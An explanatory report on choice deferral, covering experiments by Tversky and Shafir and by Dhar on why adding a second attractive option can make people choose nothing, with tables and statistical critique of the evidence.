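# Choice deferral: when adding an attractive option makes people choose nothing

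## What does it mean to defer a choice?

Choice deferral means selecting none of the options on offer, whether by waiting, searching for more options or keeping the default, which is whatever happens if the decision maker selects nothing. It occurs in important decisions. Gerasimou (2020), in *Decision Conflict, Power Logit, and the Deferral Outside Option*, mentions employees who go months without choosing a pension plan and patients who put off choosing between two recommended treatments, often harming their health. People often defer because they want none of the options. Deferral is harder to explain when someone would have taken an option offered alone but takes nothing when a second good option is added.

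In *Reason-based choice*, Shafir, Simonson and Tversky (1993) retell a story that the economist Thomas Schelling told about himself. Schelling had decided to buy an encyclopedia for his children, but the bookstore had two attractive ones. He found it difficult to choose between them and bought neither. If the store had stocked only one, he would happily have bought it.

Researchers disagree about whether adding an attractive option regularly makes people defer a choice. In *Choice under Conflict*, Tversky and Shafir (1992) reported experiments in which people deferred more when the set of options grew or improved. Evangelidis, Levav and Simonson (2023) cast doubt on those results with 40 replications in *A Reexamination of the Impact of Decision Conflict on Choice Deferral*. In *Multiple Suggested Care Alternatives and Decision-Making of Primary Care Physicians*, Altinger, Maher and colleagues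 (2025) found that doctors were more willing to change a treatment plan when they saw several alternatives instead of one. But in the March 2026 version of his paper, Gerasimou still calls it "a well-established fact" that people often choose nothing when they find the options hard to compare.

### Four things that researchers count as deferral

Not choosing can mean several things. *The dynamics of deferred decision* (Bhatia and Mullett, 2016) gives the example of a man who turns on the television and finds an action film and a documentary. If he picks neither, he may mean to decide later, he may hope that something else comes on, or he may have given up on films for the night. Experimenters cannot see which of these a participant has in mind. They can offer a no-choice option, an answer that lets the participant take none of the options, but its wording has varied, and the different versions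 do not all measure the same thing.

The plainest way to defer a choice is to wait. In one of Tversky and Shafir's scenarios, a shopper passes a one-day clearance sale of CD players and can buy one or "wait until you learn more about the various models". The shop is imaginary, so the participant loses nothing by waiting. Nobody finds out, either, whether the participant would have come back the next week and bought a player. For this reason, Gerasimou concedes in *Indecisiveness, Undesirability and Overload Revealed Through Rational Choice Deferral* (2016) that "deferral" is a slightly misleading word for what such studies record, which is a single decision at a single moment.

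A study tests deferral more strictly when participants must give something up to search for more options. Shafir and colleagues describe a study in which people could take one of two gambles or pay $1 to add another, drawn at random from a list of twelve they had already read. The researchers told them that they would play the gamble they chose and that their payment would depend on their winnings minus any fee. In a parallel version about student apartments, people who kept searching risked losing one or both of the apartments they had already found.

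Asking for information is also different, because the person asking has not yet turned anything down. *Consumer Preference for a No-Choice Option* (Dhar, 1997) separated it from search. Participants imagined shopping for speakers, an answering machine, a laptop and an electric shaver. They could choose to collect more information or to look for new alternatives, and were warned that the products on show might be gone if they looked elsewhere. The CD-player answer combines both acts with waiting, so a participant who chooses it may want any of the three.

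People can keep a default without planning to choose later. In one experiment, students who had earned $1.50 for filling in a questionnaire could swap the money for a metal pen. Another group could swap it for either that pen or a pair of plastic pens. Students who did nothing kept the $1.50, with no later chance to decide and no prospect of a better prize.

Whether keeping a default counts as deferral depends on the default. Gerasimou (2016) compares two people looking at the same insurance policies. One already has a policy and keeps it, so he has chosen a specific option that he can compare with the others on price and cover. The other has no insurance and buys none, which may leave her worse off than any of the policies would. Only the uninsured person defers in Gerasimou's sense. By that standard, keeping the $1.50 is a borderline case. So are the decisions in the trial by Altinger and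 colleagues, where doctors who declined the suggested drugs went ahead with an existing plan, which was a referral to a surgeon in one scenario and a repeat opioid prescription in the other. A doctor may stay with such a plan because she thinks it is the best one. This report, like most of the experimental work, uses "deferral" for both kinds of case, but the difference may matter when two studies disagree.

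*The psychology of doing nothing* (Anderson, 2003) reviews why people avoid decisions and groups choice deferral with three related tendencies: status quo bias (a preference for the current state of affairs), omission bias (a preference for harm caused by inaction over harm caused by action) and inaction inertia (the tendency to pass up a good offer after missing a better one). Anderson traces all four to common causes, but a person can show any of them without being torn between two options.

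### Value maximization and regularity

Schelling's story looks odd only if we assume value maximization, the principle that a person gives each option a value and picks the one with the highest. The principle easily covers people who choose nothing because, as Dhar notes, utility theory can treat taking nothing as another option with its own value.

Suppose five parents visit Schelling's bookstore. Each puts a value of 50 on keeping the money and going home, and each has a fixed value for encyclopedia A and for encyclopedia B. (The numbers are invented.)

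| Parent | Buying nothing | A | B | Choice when only A is there | Choice when A and B are there |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 80 | 70 | A | A |
| 2 | 50 | 60 | 90 | A | B |
| 3 | 50 | 65 | 65 | A | A or B |
| 4 | 50 | 30 | 75 | nothing | B |
| 5 | 50 | 40 | 20 | nothing | nothing |

Two of the five parents buy nothing when A is the only book, and one buys nothing when both books are available. Under value maximization, adding B can never increase the number who buy nothing, whatever values the parents assign. A parent who buys nothing when both books are available must value 50 above A and above B, so she would also have bought nothing when only A was available. Parent 3 values the two books equally, but she still buys one under value maximization because she prefers either book to none. She can choose between them at random.

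The result survives if choices have some randomness in them. In the standard model that economists use for such data, the logit, the chance of picking an option is its value divided by the sum of all the values on the menu. Gerasimou writes out the version with a no-choice option:

share choosing nothing = u(nothing) / [u(A) + u(B) + u(nothing)]

In a simple model, the share of people who choose nothing equals the value of choosing nothing divided by the total value of everything on the menu, including choosing nothing. If choosing nothing has value 1 and option A has value 2, a third of people choose nothing. Adding option B, also with value 2, lowers the share to a fifth. Any new option with positive value lowers it, because the total grows while the value of choosing nothing stays the same. Gerasimou proposes letting the value of choosing nothing change with the menu, so adding an option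 need not lower the share.

Regularity is the general condition that adding an option cannot raise the share of people who choose an option that was already available. Choosing nothing is always available, so an experiment violates regularity if adding a second good product raises the share of people who choose nothing. Whether those people are making a mistake is a separate question.

The proof above holds the value of going home without a book fixed at 50, and a good part of the argument over these experiments is about that assumption. Shafir and colleagues accept that regularity need hold only if the added option brings no new and relevant information. A parent who sees two good encyclopedias at a low price may conclude that bargains are common and that next month's will be better. If this raises parent 3's value for going home without a book from 50 to, say, 70, she leaves with nothing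 and is still maximizing value. Dhar makes the same point from the theory of search, in which shoppers learn what is on the market from the products they see. The form of deferral therefore matters. In the imaginary shop, the participant could learn something about prices elsewhere from a second CD player. But the people offered a further gamble for $1 had already read the whole list, and the students with $1.50 had no later offer to wait for, so a rise in deferral in either setting is harder to explain as sensible shopping.

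Gerasimou's 2016 paper separates three reasons for deferral: no option is good enough, the person cannot compare the options, or the menu is too long or complex. Someone who has a stable idea of "good enough" and rejects everything below it, like parent 5, is maximizing value. The other two reasons do not fit value maximization, and an experimenter who wants to study them has to make sure that participants would accept each option if it were offered alone.

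### Dominance and decision conflict

A dominated option is no better than another in any respect and worse in at least one. Bhatia and Mullett illustrate this with options written as pairs of scores on two equally important attributes, which for a film might be how exciting and how informative it is. The option (7, 3) dominates (6.5, 2.5) because it scores higher on both attributes, so the choice between them is trivial. Choosing between (7, 3) and (2.5, 6.5) is harder because each option is better on one attribute, and the chooser has to decide how much excitement a given amount of information is worth. Someone who simply added up the scores would find both choices equally easy, since the totals are 10 and 9 each time.

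Psychologists use the term decision conflict for difficulty in choosing because each option is better than the other in some respect. Shafir and colleagues argue that it arises when a person has good reasons for and against each option, or conflicting reasons for competing options, and that reasons are harder to weigh against each other than numbers are. On their account, a second good encyclopedia can weaken the case for buying the first, because "it is a good encyclopedia" is no longer a reason to choose one over the other. A clearly worse second encyclopedia would not weaken the case and might even strengthen it.

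Options that are nearly equal in value can be easy or hard to choose between, as an example that goes back to the statistician Leonard Savage shows. Someone who cannot decide between a trip to Paris and a trip to Rome is offered a third option, the Rome trip with a free drink. The three trips are worth almost exactly the same to this person. Choosing between the two Rome trips is easy, because one is the other plus a drink. Choosing between Paris and Rome with a drink is as hard as before, because a drink is too minor to decide which city to visit.

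The lecture slides *Heuristic Choice Models*, by the psychologist Jerome Busemeyer, give a numerical version of this example with a dollar in place of the drink. Suppose each city is worth 1,000 and the drink 1. If the chance of picking a trip is its share of the total value, as in the logit, then people offered Rome and Rome with a drink take the drink 1,001 times in 2,001, or about 50.02% of the time, which is absurd. Busemeyer's slides use a different model, elimination by aspects, in which a person considers one feature at a time, with more important features more likely to be considered, and eliminates any option that lacks it. A feature that both options share eliminates neither, so only the features that differ affect the choice. Rome with a drink has one feature that plain Rome lacks, worth 1, and plain Rome has none that Rome with a drink lacks, so the chance of picking the drink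 is 1/(1 + 0), or 100%. When the alternative is Paris, the features that differ are worth 1,001 and 1,000, so the chance of picking Rome with a drink is again 50.02%. (The slides give 0.499 here, which is an arithmetic error.) The drink therefore determines the choice between the two Rome trips but has almost no effect on the choice between Rome and Paris.

Neither calculation includes a no-choice option, so neither is a theory of deferral. But they do show that the total value of the options is a poor guide to how hard the choice is. They also show why the traveller should not be described as indifferent. If Paris and Rome were exactly equal to her, as the two books were for parent 3, the drink would make her choose Rome every time. Dhar distinguishes indifference, where a person does not care which option she gets and may as well pick at random, from indecision, where she is not yet ready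 to commit. Tversky and Shafir's explanation of deferral requires indecision.

The idea of conflict is much older than these experiments. Evangelidis and colleagues trace it to the psychologists Kurt Lewin in 1933 and Neal Miller in 1944, and to a 1977 book by Irving Janis and Leon Mann, who defined it as "simultaneous opposing tendencies to accept and reject a given course of action". According to Dhar, the early experiments measured how long people took to decide, not whether they decided at all.

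Despite this history, conflict still has no precise definition, as Dhar also remarks. Two equally attractive apartments can differ in two respects or in six, by a little or by a lot. If conflict comes from the trade-offs, then apartments with nearly the same rent and nearly the same walk to campus should cause little of it. Leon Festinger, the psychologist known for the theory of cognitive dissonance, held that conflict shrinks as options become more alike. Dhar thinks conflict depends on the attractiveness difference, meaning how far apart two options are in overall appeal to the person choosing. On that view, two nearly identical apartments can be enough to make someone hesitate. An experimenter who wants to raise conflict therefore has to decide which of these to change, and different experimenters have changed different things.

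## What did Tversky and Shafir find in 1992?

In *Choice under Conflict*, published in *Psychological Science* in November 1992, the psychologists Amos Tversky of Stanford and Eldar Shafir of Princeton gave some participants two options that were each better in some respect. Others had only one option, or two of which one was clearly worse. Tversky and Shafir reported that the first group, which faced the harder choice, more often waited, kept searching or stayed with the default. A year later, Shafir and colleagues used the same experiments to develop an explanation.

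### Paying for another option

In the search study, people read the whole list of options first. They could then pay $1 to add another gamble from the list or, when choosing apartments, risk losing one to keep looking. Everyone started with the same good option and one alternative, and only the alternative differed.

| Task | Option that everyone had | Alternative in the conflict pair | Alternative in the dominance pair |
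|---|---|---|---|
| Gambles | 65% chance of $15 | 30% chance of $35 | 65% chance of $14 |
| Apartments | $290 a month, 25 minutes from campus | $350 a month, 7 minutes from campus | $330 a month, 25 minutes from campus |

In the conflict pair, the $35 gamble pays more but less often. The average payoffs are close, at $9.75 for the $15 gamble and $10.50 for the $35 one, so the averages alone don't settle the choice for anyone who cares about risk. In the dominance pair, nobody has a reason to choose the $14 gamble.

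The comparison tests whether people maximize value. A value maximizer pays $1 for another gamble only if she expects it to improve on her best current one by more than the fee. In the dominance pair, her best gamble is the $15 one. The conflict pair also includes the $15 gamble, along with a $35 one she may prefer, so her best gamble there is at least as good, whatever her taste for risk, and leaves no more room for improvement. The dominance group also has a further reason to search, because someone who would love the $35 gamble might draw it from the list. If everyone maximizes value, the conflict group should therefore search no more often than the dominance group.

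Averaged over gambles and apartments, people asked for another option 64% of the time with a conflict pair and 40% of the time with a dominance pair. They had already read the whole list, so they learned nothing new from the pair about what else they might find.

The study had no group with only one gamble, so we can't tell how much of the 24-point gap came from conflict making people search. Some of it may have come from the dominated option making people settle, because people may like the $15 gamble more when a slightly worse version is beside it. A value maximizer would ignore the $14 gamble, so the search rate for the $15 gamble alone would also be 40%. Either effect would be a problem for value maximization, but only the effect of conflict would explain why Schelling left the bookstore without an encyclopedia.

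### The one-day sale

In the CD-player study, three groups imagined a clearance sale where they could buy a popular Sony for $99, well below its list price, or wait. The first group had only those two choices. The second could also buy a top-of-the-line Aiwa for $169, also well below list price. The third could also buy an inferior Aiwa at its regular price of $105, which made the Sony both better and cheaper.

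| Players on offer | Students | Bought the Sony | Bought the Aiwa | Waited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sony only | 121 | 66% | – | 34% |
| Sony and top-of-the-line Aiwa | 124 | 27% | 27% | 46% |
| Sony and inferior Aiwa | 62 | 73% | 3% | 24% |

When the good Aiwa was offered alongside the Sony, the Sony's share fell by 39 points. Of these, 27 went to the Aiwa and 12 to waiting, which rose from 34% to 46%. Under regularity, the waiting share cannot rise when an option is added. The logit formula from the previous section gives a more specific figure. If 34% wait when only the Sony is available, the Sony's value is about 1.9 times that of waiting. The two players sold equally well side by side, so the Aiwa should have the same value, and the formula then puts the waiting share at about 20%, less than half the observed share.

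The evidence is weaker than these percentages suggest. When both good players were on sale, 57 of 124 students waited, compared with 41 of 121 when only the Sony was. If the second player made no difference, a gap at least this large in either direction would still occur by chance a little over 5% of the time. Shafir and colleagues report a figure below 5%, which is right if one counts only gaps in the direction they predicted. The results are compatible with a true difference anywhere between zero and about 24 percentage points.

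The study's firmest result is that more people waited when the Sony was shown with a good Aiwa (46%) than with an inferior one (24%). That gap is much harder to attribute to chance than the one between the Sony alone (34%) and the Sony with the inferior Aiwa (24%), which chance would produce about 18% of the time because the inferior-Aiwa group had only 62 students. The increase from 34% with the Sony alone to 46% with the good Aiwa, which matches Schelling's story of one good product becoming two, is a shakier result.

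The order of the waiting shares also fits the sensible reason to wait from the previous section, that two good bargains suggest more to come. A Sony on sale next to an inferior Aiwa at full price suggests instead that bargains are rare and the student should take this one. Shafir and colleagues concede that someone could argue this way.

The products make the study hard to repeat. A student in the early 1990s could judge whether $99 was a good price for a Sony CD player. A student today probably could not, and might wait simply because she has no use for a CD player at any price. The large replications described in a later section therefore had to test whether the result holds for people in general or only for particular products and prices.

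### Pens for real money

The pen study was meant to answer the objection about bargains. Half of its 80 students could swap their $1.50 for the metal Zebra pen. The other half could swap it for either the Zebra or the pair of plastic Pilot pens. The students could see the prizes, heard that each normally cost a little over $2, and received whatever they picked.

Of the students offered only the Zebra, 25% kept the $1.50. Of those offered a choice of the Zebra or the Pilots, 53% kept it, even though each prize was priced higher than $1.50.

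The students had no later offer to wait for, so hope of a better deal cannot explain this rise. The pen study also supports the CD result better than the search study does, because it too adds a second good option to the first, and it uses real money.

The study was still small. About 10 of 40 students kept the money in one group and about 21 of 40 in the other, so the finding rests on a difference of roughly 11 people. The data are compatible with a true difference anywhere from 7 to 48 points. The stakes were also small. Taking a pen instead of the money gained a student about 50 cents at shop prices, and a student who already had plenty of pens might reasonably prefer the cash, although that should apply equally to both groups. This study best rules out the sensible reasons for waiting, but the students had no later chance to choose. As the previous section explained, that makes it doubtful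 whether keeping the $1.50 counts as deferral at all.

Shafir and colleagues compare it with an experiment by Simonson and Tversky in which the added pen was a bad one. Of 106 people, 64% took $6 in cash over an elegant Cross pen. When another 115 people could also choose a distinctly less attractive pen, only 2% did, but the share taking the Cross pen rose from 36% to 46% and the share taking cash fell to 52%. The evidence for that rise is weak by the usual standards. The pattern is the same as in the CD player sale, though, where more people bought a player when an inferior Aiwa was also on offer, and fewer did when a good one was.

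### More time and fewer questionnaires

Tversky and Shafir also ran a study that didn't involve choosing between options. They offered students a payment for completing and returning a long questionnaire. One group had five days, another had three weeks, and a third had no deadline. The return rates were 60%, 42% and 25%, respectively.

A longer deadline, or none, cannot make the offer worse, because a student can still finish within five days. A value maximizer who would do the work with a five-day deadline should therefore also do it with more time. As in the other results, people had more opportunities and fewer of them accepted what was offered.

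But the students had only one questionnaire and no alternative to compare it with. Other activities competed for their time each day, but this was as true for the group with five days as for the others. Students who never returned the questionnaire may not have decided anything, and some probably just kept putting it off. In *Decision Under Conflict*, his final report to the Air Force office that funded the research, Tversky (1992) treated the two findings as parallel: adding options makes people more likely to defer a decision, and adding time makes them more likely to delay an action. The parallel is suggestive, but the questionnaire figures are evidence about procrastination and would look the same if decision conflict had no effect.

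### Looking for a reason

Shafir and colleagues explain why a second good option can stop someone from taking the first by comparing two ways of explaining decisions. Economists typically assume that people maximize value, while historians and lawyers explain a decision by the arguments for and against it. Shafir and colleagues think the second approach is closer to how people deal with hard choices. Someone choosing between two jobs usually looks for an argument that settles the matter rather than estimating the total worth of each. She does this partly to be able to explain herself to others and partly to feel she chose correctly. If she finds no such argument, she may put the decision off, perhaps indefinitely, even though she would rather have either job than stay where she is.

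In the CD sale, a student who sees only the Sony has three reasons to buy it: it is popular, it is cheap, and the sale ends today. All three still hold when the top-of-the-line Aiwa is added, but none of them is a reason to buy the Sony instead of the Aiwa. Adding the inferior Aiwa gives her another reason to buy the Sony, which is clearly the better of the two. The apartments work the same way. It is easy to choose an apartment that is just as far from campus as the other and $40 cheaper, but there is no obvious answer to whether 18 minutes' less travel is worth $60 a month.

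If people defer because they lack a reason to choose, they should also defer when there is only one option but their reason for taking it is unclear. Tversky and Shafir tested this in a separate 1992 paper. Students imagined that they had just taken a tough exam and could buy a very cheap five-day Christmas trip to Hawaii. The offer expired the next day, but they could pay a nonrefundable $5 fee to extend it by a day.

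| What the student knew | Bought the trip | Did not buy | Paid $5 to wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| She had passed | 54% | 16% | 30% |
| She had failed | 57% | 12% | 31% |
| The result would come out the day after the offer expired | 32% | 7% | 61% |

Most students who knew their result bought the trip, whether they had passed or failed, yet most students who did not know it paid to find out before deciding. The result could still have mattered to individual students if some would travel only to celebrate and others only to recover. To check, the researchers gave both the pass and fail versions to another 123 students, and two thirds made the same decision in each. About a third could therefore have used the information, but 61% paid for it. Shafir and colleagues explain the difference by the students' reasons for going. A student who has passed goes to Hawaii as a reward and one who has failed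 goes for consolation, but a student who does not know the result has neither reason yet.

Uncertainty by itself might put people off, and a pair of gambling problems separates that possibility from the lack of a reason. Students imagined that they had already played a gamble with an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100, and said whether they would play it again. Of those who knew they had won, 69% would play again, as would 59% of those who knew they had lost. Only 36% would do so when they did not know. The researchers then added $400 to both results of the earlier gamble, so that the student had won either $600 or $300 and could not end up behind. Now the same argument for playing again applied in both cases, and 73% of the students who did not know their result would play, about as many as among those who did. The students were just as uncertain as before, and it no longer held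 them back. (Turning down a gamble is not the same as deferring, so this supports the role of reasons more than it supports the account of waiting.)

People also seem to need a justification more when somebody else will ask for one. In *Choice Based on Reasons* (1989), Simonson found that adding a clearly inferior option led more people to choose the option that beat it, and that this effect was larger when participants expected to justify their choice to others. When he had people talk through their choices, one of the considerations they mentioned was that an option was better than the inferior one.

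The reason-based account does not predict who will find a reason to choose and who will go home to think about it. In one of the experiments that support the account, the psychologist Paul Slovic had people fill in a missing amount to make two gift packages equally attractive to them. For instance, one held $20 in cash and $18 in coupons, and the other held $32 in coupons and an amount of cash for the participant to fill in. A week later he asked them to choose between the packages. If the packages were equally attractive, about half the choices should have gone each way, but 88% of people took the package that was better on whichever feature, cash or coupons, they considered more important. So people can find a reason to break a tie, and a shopper who cares more about price than about sound quality could do the same and buy the Sony.

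Shafir and colleagues acknowledge that almost anything can count as a reason, so people can find one for any decision after the fact. Asking people for their reasons does not solve this, because they are sometimes unaware of what moved them and sincerely give a false explanation. Shafir and colleagues therefore use "reasons" to mean any factors that affect a decision, whether or not the person could name them. This definition makes the idea easier to defend but harder to test, since waiting can then be taken as evidence that a reason was missing. The researchers reply that thinking about reasons led them to experiments they would not have run by thinking only about values, and they do not ask anyone to give up value-based models. Their account excludes choices that people make on a feeling or by routine.

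Although the explanation is vague, it yields a clear prediction. A dominated alternative gives people a reason to choose the better option, and a rival with its own advantages takes a reason away, so people should defer less in the first case and more in the second, even when their best option is equally good in both. The search study and the CD sale support this prediction, with the reservations about size and products already given. They do not establish that the missing reason causes the deferral, because in both experiments the options that were hard to justify choosing were also hard to rank. Dhar attributes the hesitation to people's uncertainty about their own preferences when options are close in attractiveness, and the CD sale results would be the same if he were right.

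## Do people defer more when the options are close in value?

Tversky and Shafir attributed deferral to decision conflict. In a 1997 article, the marketing researcher Ravi Dhar agreed that adding a second good option makes people hold back, but he argued that they defer when the options are close in attractiveness, because none stands out as the best. If he is right, the number and size of the trade-offs between features should not matter. He tested the idea in seven studies of hypothetical decisions, with about 1,340 students in all.

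The two explanations are hard to separate because they usually apply to the same menus. Two equally good apartments, one cheaper and one closer to campus, are close in value and involve a trade-off. Dhar therefore looked for changes to the menu that should affect deferral under only one explanation.

| Change to the menu | If trade-offs cause deferral | If a small attractiveness difference causes it |
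|---|---|---|
| The second good option differs on more features | More deferral | No change |
| The second good option differs by larger amounts | More deferral | No change |
| The second option is clearly inferior | No change from one option alone | Less deferral |

In the last row, a rise in purchases would count only against a theory based on trade-offs alone. Dhar reasons that a single option involves no conflict and that a clearly worse one adds none, so a theory of conflict gives no reason for purchases to rise. But the reason-based account of Shafir and colleagues also predicts a rise.

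Dhar's claim also needs a qualification, because closeness alone does not make people hesitate. He notes that choosing between two cans of Coke is trivial. In Tversky and Shafir's search study, the $15 gamble pays on average $0.65 more than the $14 gamble it dominates and $0.75 less than the $35 gamble. The two pairs are about equally close in average payoff, yet people searched for other options much less often when one gamble dominated the other.

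Dhar attributes deferral to slight preferences that might reverse. He argues that people often work out what they want only when they have to choose, so a shopper who slightly prefers one laptop may suspect that she would prefer the other if she gave a little more weight to price. He calls this preference uncertainty. Doing nothing then appeals to her because it keeps both laptops available and spares her the regret of picking the wrong one.

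### Adding a second product

Study 1 was the imaginary shopping trip for speakers, an answering machine, a laptop and a shaver, and 190 students in a marketing course took part. About 50 students saw each of four menus. One menu had a single good product. The others added an equally attractive product that differed from it on two features, an equally attractive product that differed on four, or a clearly inferior product. Another 50 students had rated the products beforehand and found the good ones about equally attractive and the inferior one less so. These are the answers for the answering machine:

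| Answer | One machine | Good second machine, two features differ | Good second machine, four features differ | Inferior second machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy | 58% | 42% | 45% | 77% |
| Get more information | 7% | 7% | 5% | 2% |
| Look for other brands | 35% | 51% | 49% | 19% |

(Two of the columns fall slightly short of 100% in the original.)

Averaged over the four products, 41% of students bought nothing when they saw only one product. Adding a second good product raised that share by 11 points, while adding an inferior one lowered it by 14 points.

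The number of trade-offs made no visible difference. On average, 53% bought nothing when the two good products differed on two features, and 51% when they differed on four. If trade-offs caused deferral, the second figure should have been higher. But groups of about 50 are too small to rule out a moderate effect. Even if every answer had come from a different student, the figures would be compatible with two extra trade-offs raising deferral by as much as 8 points.

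Dhar then used a second set of four products to test whether the size of the trade-offs matters. In this set, the added product differed from the first only in minor ways. Two autofocus cameras, for instance, had nearly the same shutter speed, focal length and weight. Under Festinger's view of conflict, adding such a similar product should cause little hesitation. But deferral still rose by 11 points, as much as with the first set.

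These results are weaker than the averages suggest. Each student answered for several products, and Dhar's test for the average of the first four gives close to the result one would get by treating each student's four answers as coming from four different people. A student who keeps looking for one product probably tends to do so for others, so the true margin of error is wider. Dhar marks the result for the speakers as significant on its own, but purchases of speakers fell only from 62% to about 51%, and with groups this small, chance would produce a gap that large more than one time in five. The 40 replications in *A Reexamination of the Impact of Decision Conflict on Choice Deferral* also cover Dhar's findings and are a much better guide to whether the effect is real.

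Almost all of the rise in deferral came from students who wanted to look for other brands, and hardly any from students who wanted more information. This is puzzling because someone torn between two answering machines would learn more by studying those two than by finding a third. Perhaps the students hoped to find one that was clearly better, but they may also have taken two good machines on sale as a sign of more bargains elsewhere.

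Dhar designed Study 2 to rule out that reasoning. He paid 300 students $2 each and showed them all the same list of five products, which were on sale at one or more outlets of a local chain. The next page listed which of the five the first outlet had in stock. They could buy there or go to another store, where they might find the other products. Because they had already seen the full list, as in Tversky and Shafir's search study, they learned nothing new from the menu itself. Dhar also asked how likely they thought they were to find a sale on other trips, and their answers did not differ between the menus.

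On average, about 36% of the students went elsewhere when the outlet had one good product and 47% to 48% when it had two, a rise of 12 points by Dhar's calculation. This is hard to reconcile with value maximization. Students who found only one of the good products had a sensible reason to move on, because they knew that the others existed and might prefer one of them. Those who found two had less reason to leave, yet more of them left. Students again went elsewhere about as often when the trade-offs between the two products were small as when they were large.

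When the outlet had one good product and one inferior one, only about 18% went elsewhere. (Dhar reports a 19-point rise in purchases, but his figures for the four products average about 17.) The inferior product cannot have persuaded students that good deals were rare, because they had already seen it on the list with all the others. It seems to have increased purchases by making the good product the obvious choice. Dhar thinks estate agents exploit this when they show a buyer several unattractive houses along with a good one.

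Outside the laboratory, a second good option can be a sensible reason to wait. Dhar mentions that Sony and Philips worried about launching the MiniDisc and the Digital Compact Cassette at the same time, because buyers might hold off. If competition between two formats makes either one more likely to disappear, waiting protects buyers from owning a player for a format that is no longer sold. The students in Study 2 did not face this risk with headphones.

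*Conflict and Loss Aversion in Multiattribute Choice* reports two experiments with imaginary choices between two options. In the first, people had more difficulty deciding when the trade-offs were large, when the options were unattractive, or both, and this was not because they had more information to process. This may not contradict Dhar, because the experiments concerned how hard a decision is, and people can find a decision hard and still make it. Dhar's products were also generally attractive, so his studies provide little evidence about choices between bad options.

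### What students said while choosing

In Study 3, Dhar examined what people think about before they defer by having 30 undergraduates individually talk through six decisions. Some menus had two equally attractive options, and others had one that was clearly better. Two judges counted the favorable remarks about each option and agreed on 86% of their classifications.

Students deferred 44% of the time when the options were equally attractive and 22% of the time when one was clearly better. When the options were equally attractive, students who deferred had expressed an average of 5.2 thoughts, compared with 4.2 for those who chose. The remarks of those who deferred were almost evenly split, with 2.6 in favor of one option and 2.4 in favor of the other. Students who chose had made 2.6 remarks in favor of the option they took and 1.4 in favor of the other.

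These counts make it unlikely that students deferred to avoid the effort of thinking. They are weaker evidence that balanced opinions cause deferral. Dhar found that the difference in favorable remarks accounted for most of the menu's effect, but a student who has already settled on one option will naturally say more in its favor. In that case the lopsided remarks would result from the decision rather than explain it.

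In contrast, the students who deferred even though one option was clearly better expressed fewer thoughts than those who chose, an average of 2.2 against 3.2. They may have quickly dismissed all the options. This fits Gerasimou's distinction between finding no option good enough and being unable to compare the options. *Choice deferral can arise from absolute evaluation or relative comparison* (2015) draws a similar distinction. Dhar's explanation applies only to people who are unsure which option is best.

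### Changing the task instead of the menu

The first three studies changed the options themselves, and a good laptop may look better next to a poor one than next to another good one. People may therefore buy more in the first case because they like the laptop more. Dhar addressed this by keeping the same two options and changing what students did before or while choosing. The table gives the share who chose nothing, averaged over the four decisions in each study.

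| Study | Options | What changed | Took nothing without the change | Took nothing with the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Two good options | Students first rated every feature | 38% | 55% |
| 5 | Two good options | Students could take both | 44.5% | 22.8% |
| 6 | Two good options | Students first put a price on features | 44.5% | 29.5% |
| 7 | One clearly better option | Students first put a price on features | 18.5% | 15.5% |

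In Study 4, 190 undergraduates chose between two vacation spots, two blind dates, two courses and two apartments. Each option had three good features and two bad ones. Half of the students first rated how much each feature made them more or less likely to choose the option. Earlier research had found that rating the features of college courses one by one makes the courses seem more alike in appeal, and Dhar expected the same effect in this study. Deferral was 17 points higher among the students who rated the features first. For the blind dates, it was 60%, compared with 38% among the others.

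The tendency of a good option to look better next to a poor one cannot explain this, because both groups saw the same pairs. Dhar also considered whether the ratings had made students more aware of the trade-offs. Rating the features narrowed the gap in how attractive students found the two options but did not change how similar they thought the options were. Once he accounted for the narrower gap, the rating task had no clear effect of its own.

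However, perceived similarity is a rough measure of how hard a trade-off is. The choice between two apartments may become harder even if they look no more alike than before. A simpler possibility is that students who had just rated two bad features of each option liked both options less. They would then defer more because neither seemed good enough, regardless of how close the options were in value.

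Study 5 tested whether students who take nothing have rejected the options. Dhar gave 280 students four decisions in which taking two things is normal, such as buying cassette tapes or admitting applicants to a college. Adding a second good option raised deferral by 18 percentage points when students could take only one. Letting them take both lowered deferral by about 21 points, to slightly below the level for a single option. In one decision, students could spend Friday night at a movie, go out to dinner, or stay home with a term paper. Of those who could choose only one outing, 16% stayed home. Of those who could do both, 2% stayed home and 66% did both.

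Students who disliked the options or expected to find better ones would have had little reason to take both. So the study suggests that many who deferred wanted something on the menu but could not say which option they wanted most. The fall in deferral does not count against value maximization, though, because permission to take both adds an option, and regularity allows deferral to fall when an option is added. Dhar replies that "both" is not a new option unless the two things are worth more together than separately, and he tried to avoid such pairs. That reply is not fully convincing, since two tapes are usually worth more than one even if they do not complement each other. Value maximization does have trouble explaining the 18-point rise in deferral when students could take only one.

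If uncertainty causes deferral, then helping people work out what they want should reduce it. In Study 6, half of 190 students first stated how many extra dollars they would pay for a better level of a feature, such as room for one more outgoing message on an answering machine. This cut deferral by 15 percentage points on average, and from 32% to 16% for the answering machine. Students in Study 4 also did extra work on the features before choosing, so the work itself cannot be what raised deferral there. They rated the features, which left them with separate impressions of each one, whereas pricing put everything on a single scale that students could add up.

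Study 7 repeated the exercise with 160 students and a pair in which one product was clearly better, and deferral fell by only 3 points, well within the range of chance. If putting a price on features had worked simply by showing students that the products were worth buying, it should have helped here too. The result therefore supports Dhar, though the comparison with Study 6 is not quite fair. Fewer than one in five students deferred in Study 7 even without the exercise, so deferral had less room to fall. Proportionally, it fell by about a third in Study 6 and about a sixth in Study 7.

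These two studies do not help decide between Dhar's explanation and Tversky and Shafir's. Practice at putting a price on features makes trade-offs easier, so someone who thinks difficult trade-offs cause deferral would expect the same results. The evidence specifically against the trade-off explanation comes from Studies 1 and 2, where more and larger trade-offs did not raise deferral, and to a lesser extent from the similarity ratings in Study 4.

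### Choosing under time pressure

Dhar and Nowlis (*The effect of time pressure on consumer choice deferral*, 1999) found over five studies that time pressure reduced deferral when the choice involved high conflict, but not when conflict was low.

They explain this by separating two decisions, which option to take and whether to take any. People in a hurry rely more on simple rules for the first decision, in which a strength on one feature cannot make up for a weakness on another. For example, a shopper with time may go back and forth over whether better sound is worth $70, while one in a hurry may just take the cheaper CD player without weighing the two. When one option is clearly better, weighing the features also produces a winner, so hurrying changes little.

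The finding counts against the idea that people defer because they have not finished thinking, since less time should then have led to more deferral. It also fits the think-aloud study, in which the students who deferred between equally attractive options had thought longer than those who chose. But it does not settle whether closeness or trade-offs cause the difficulty, because choosing by a simple rule avoids both.

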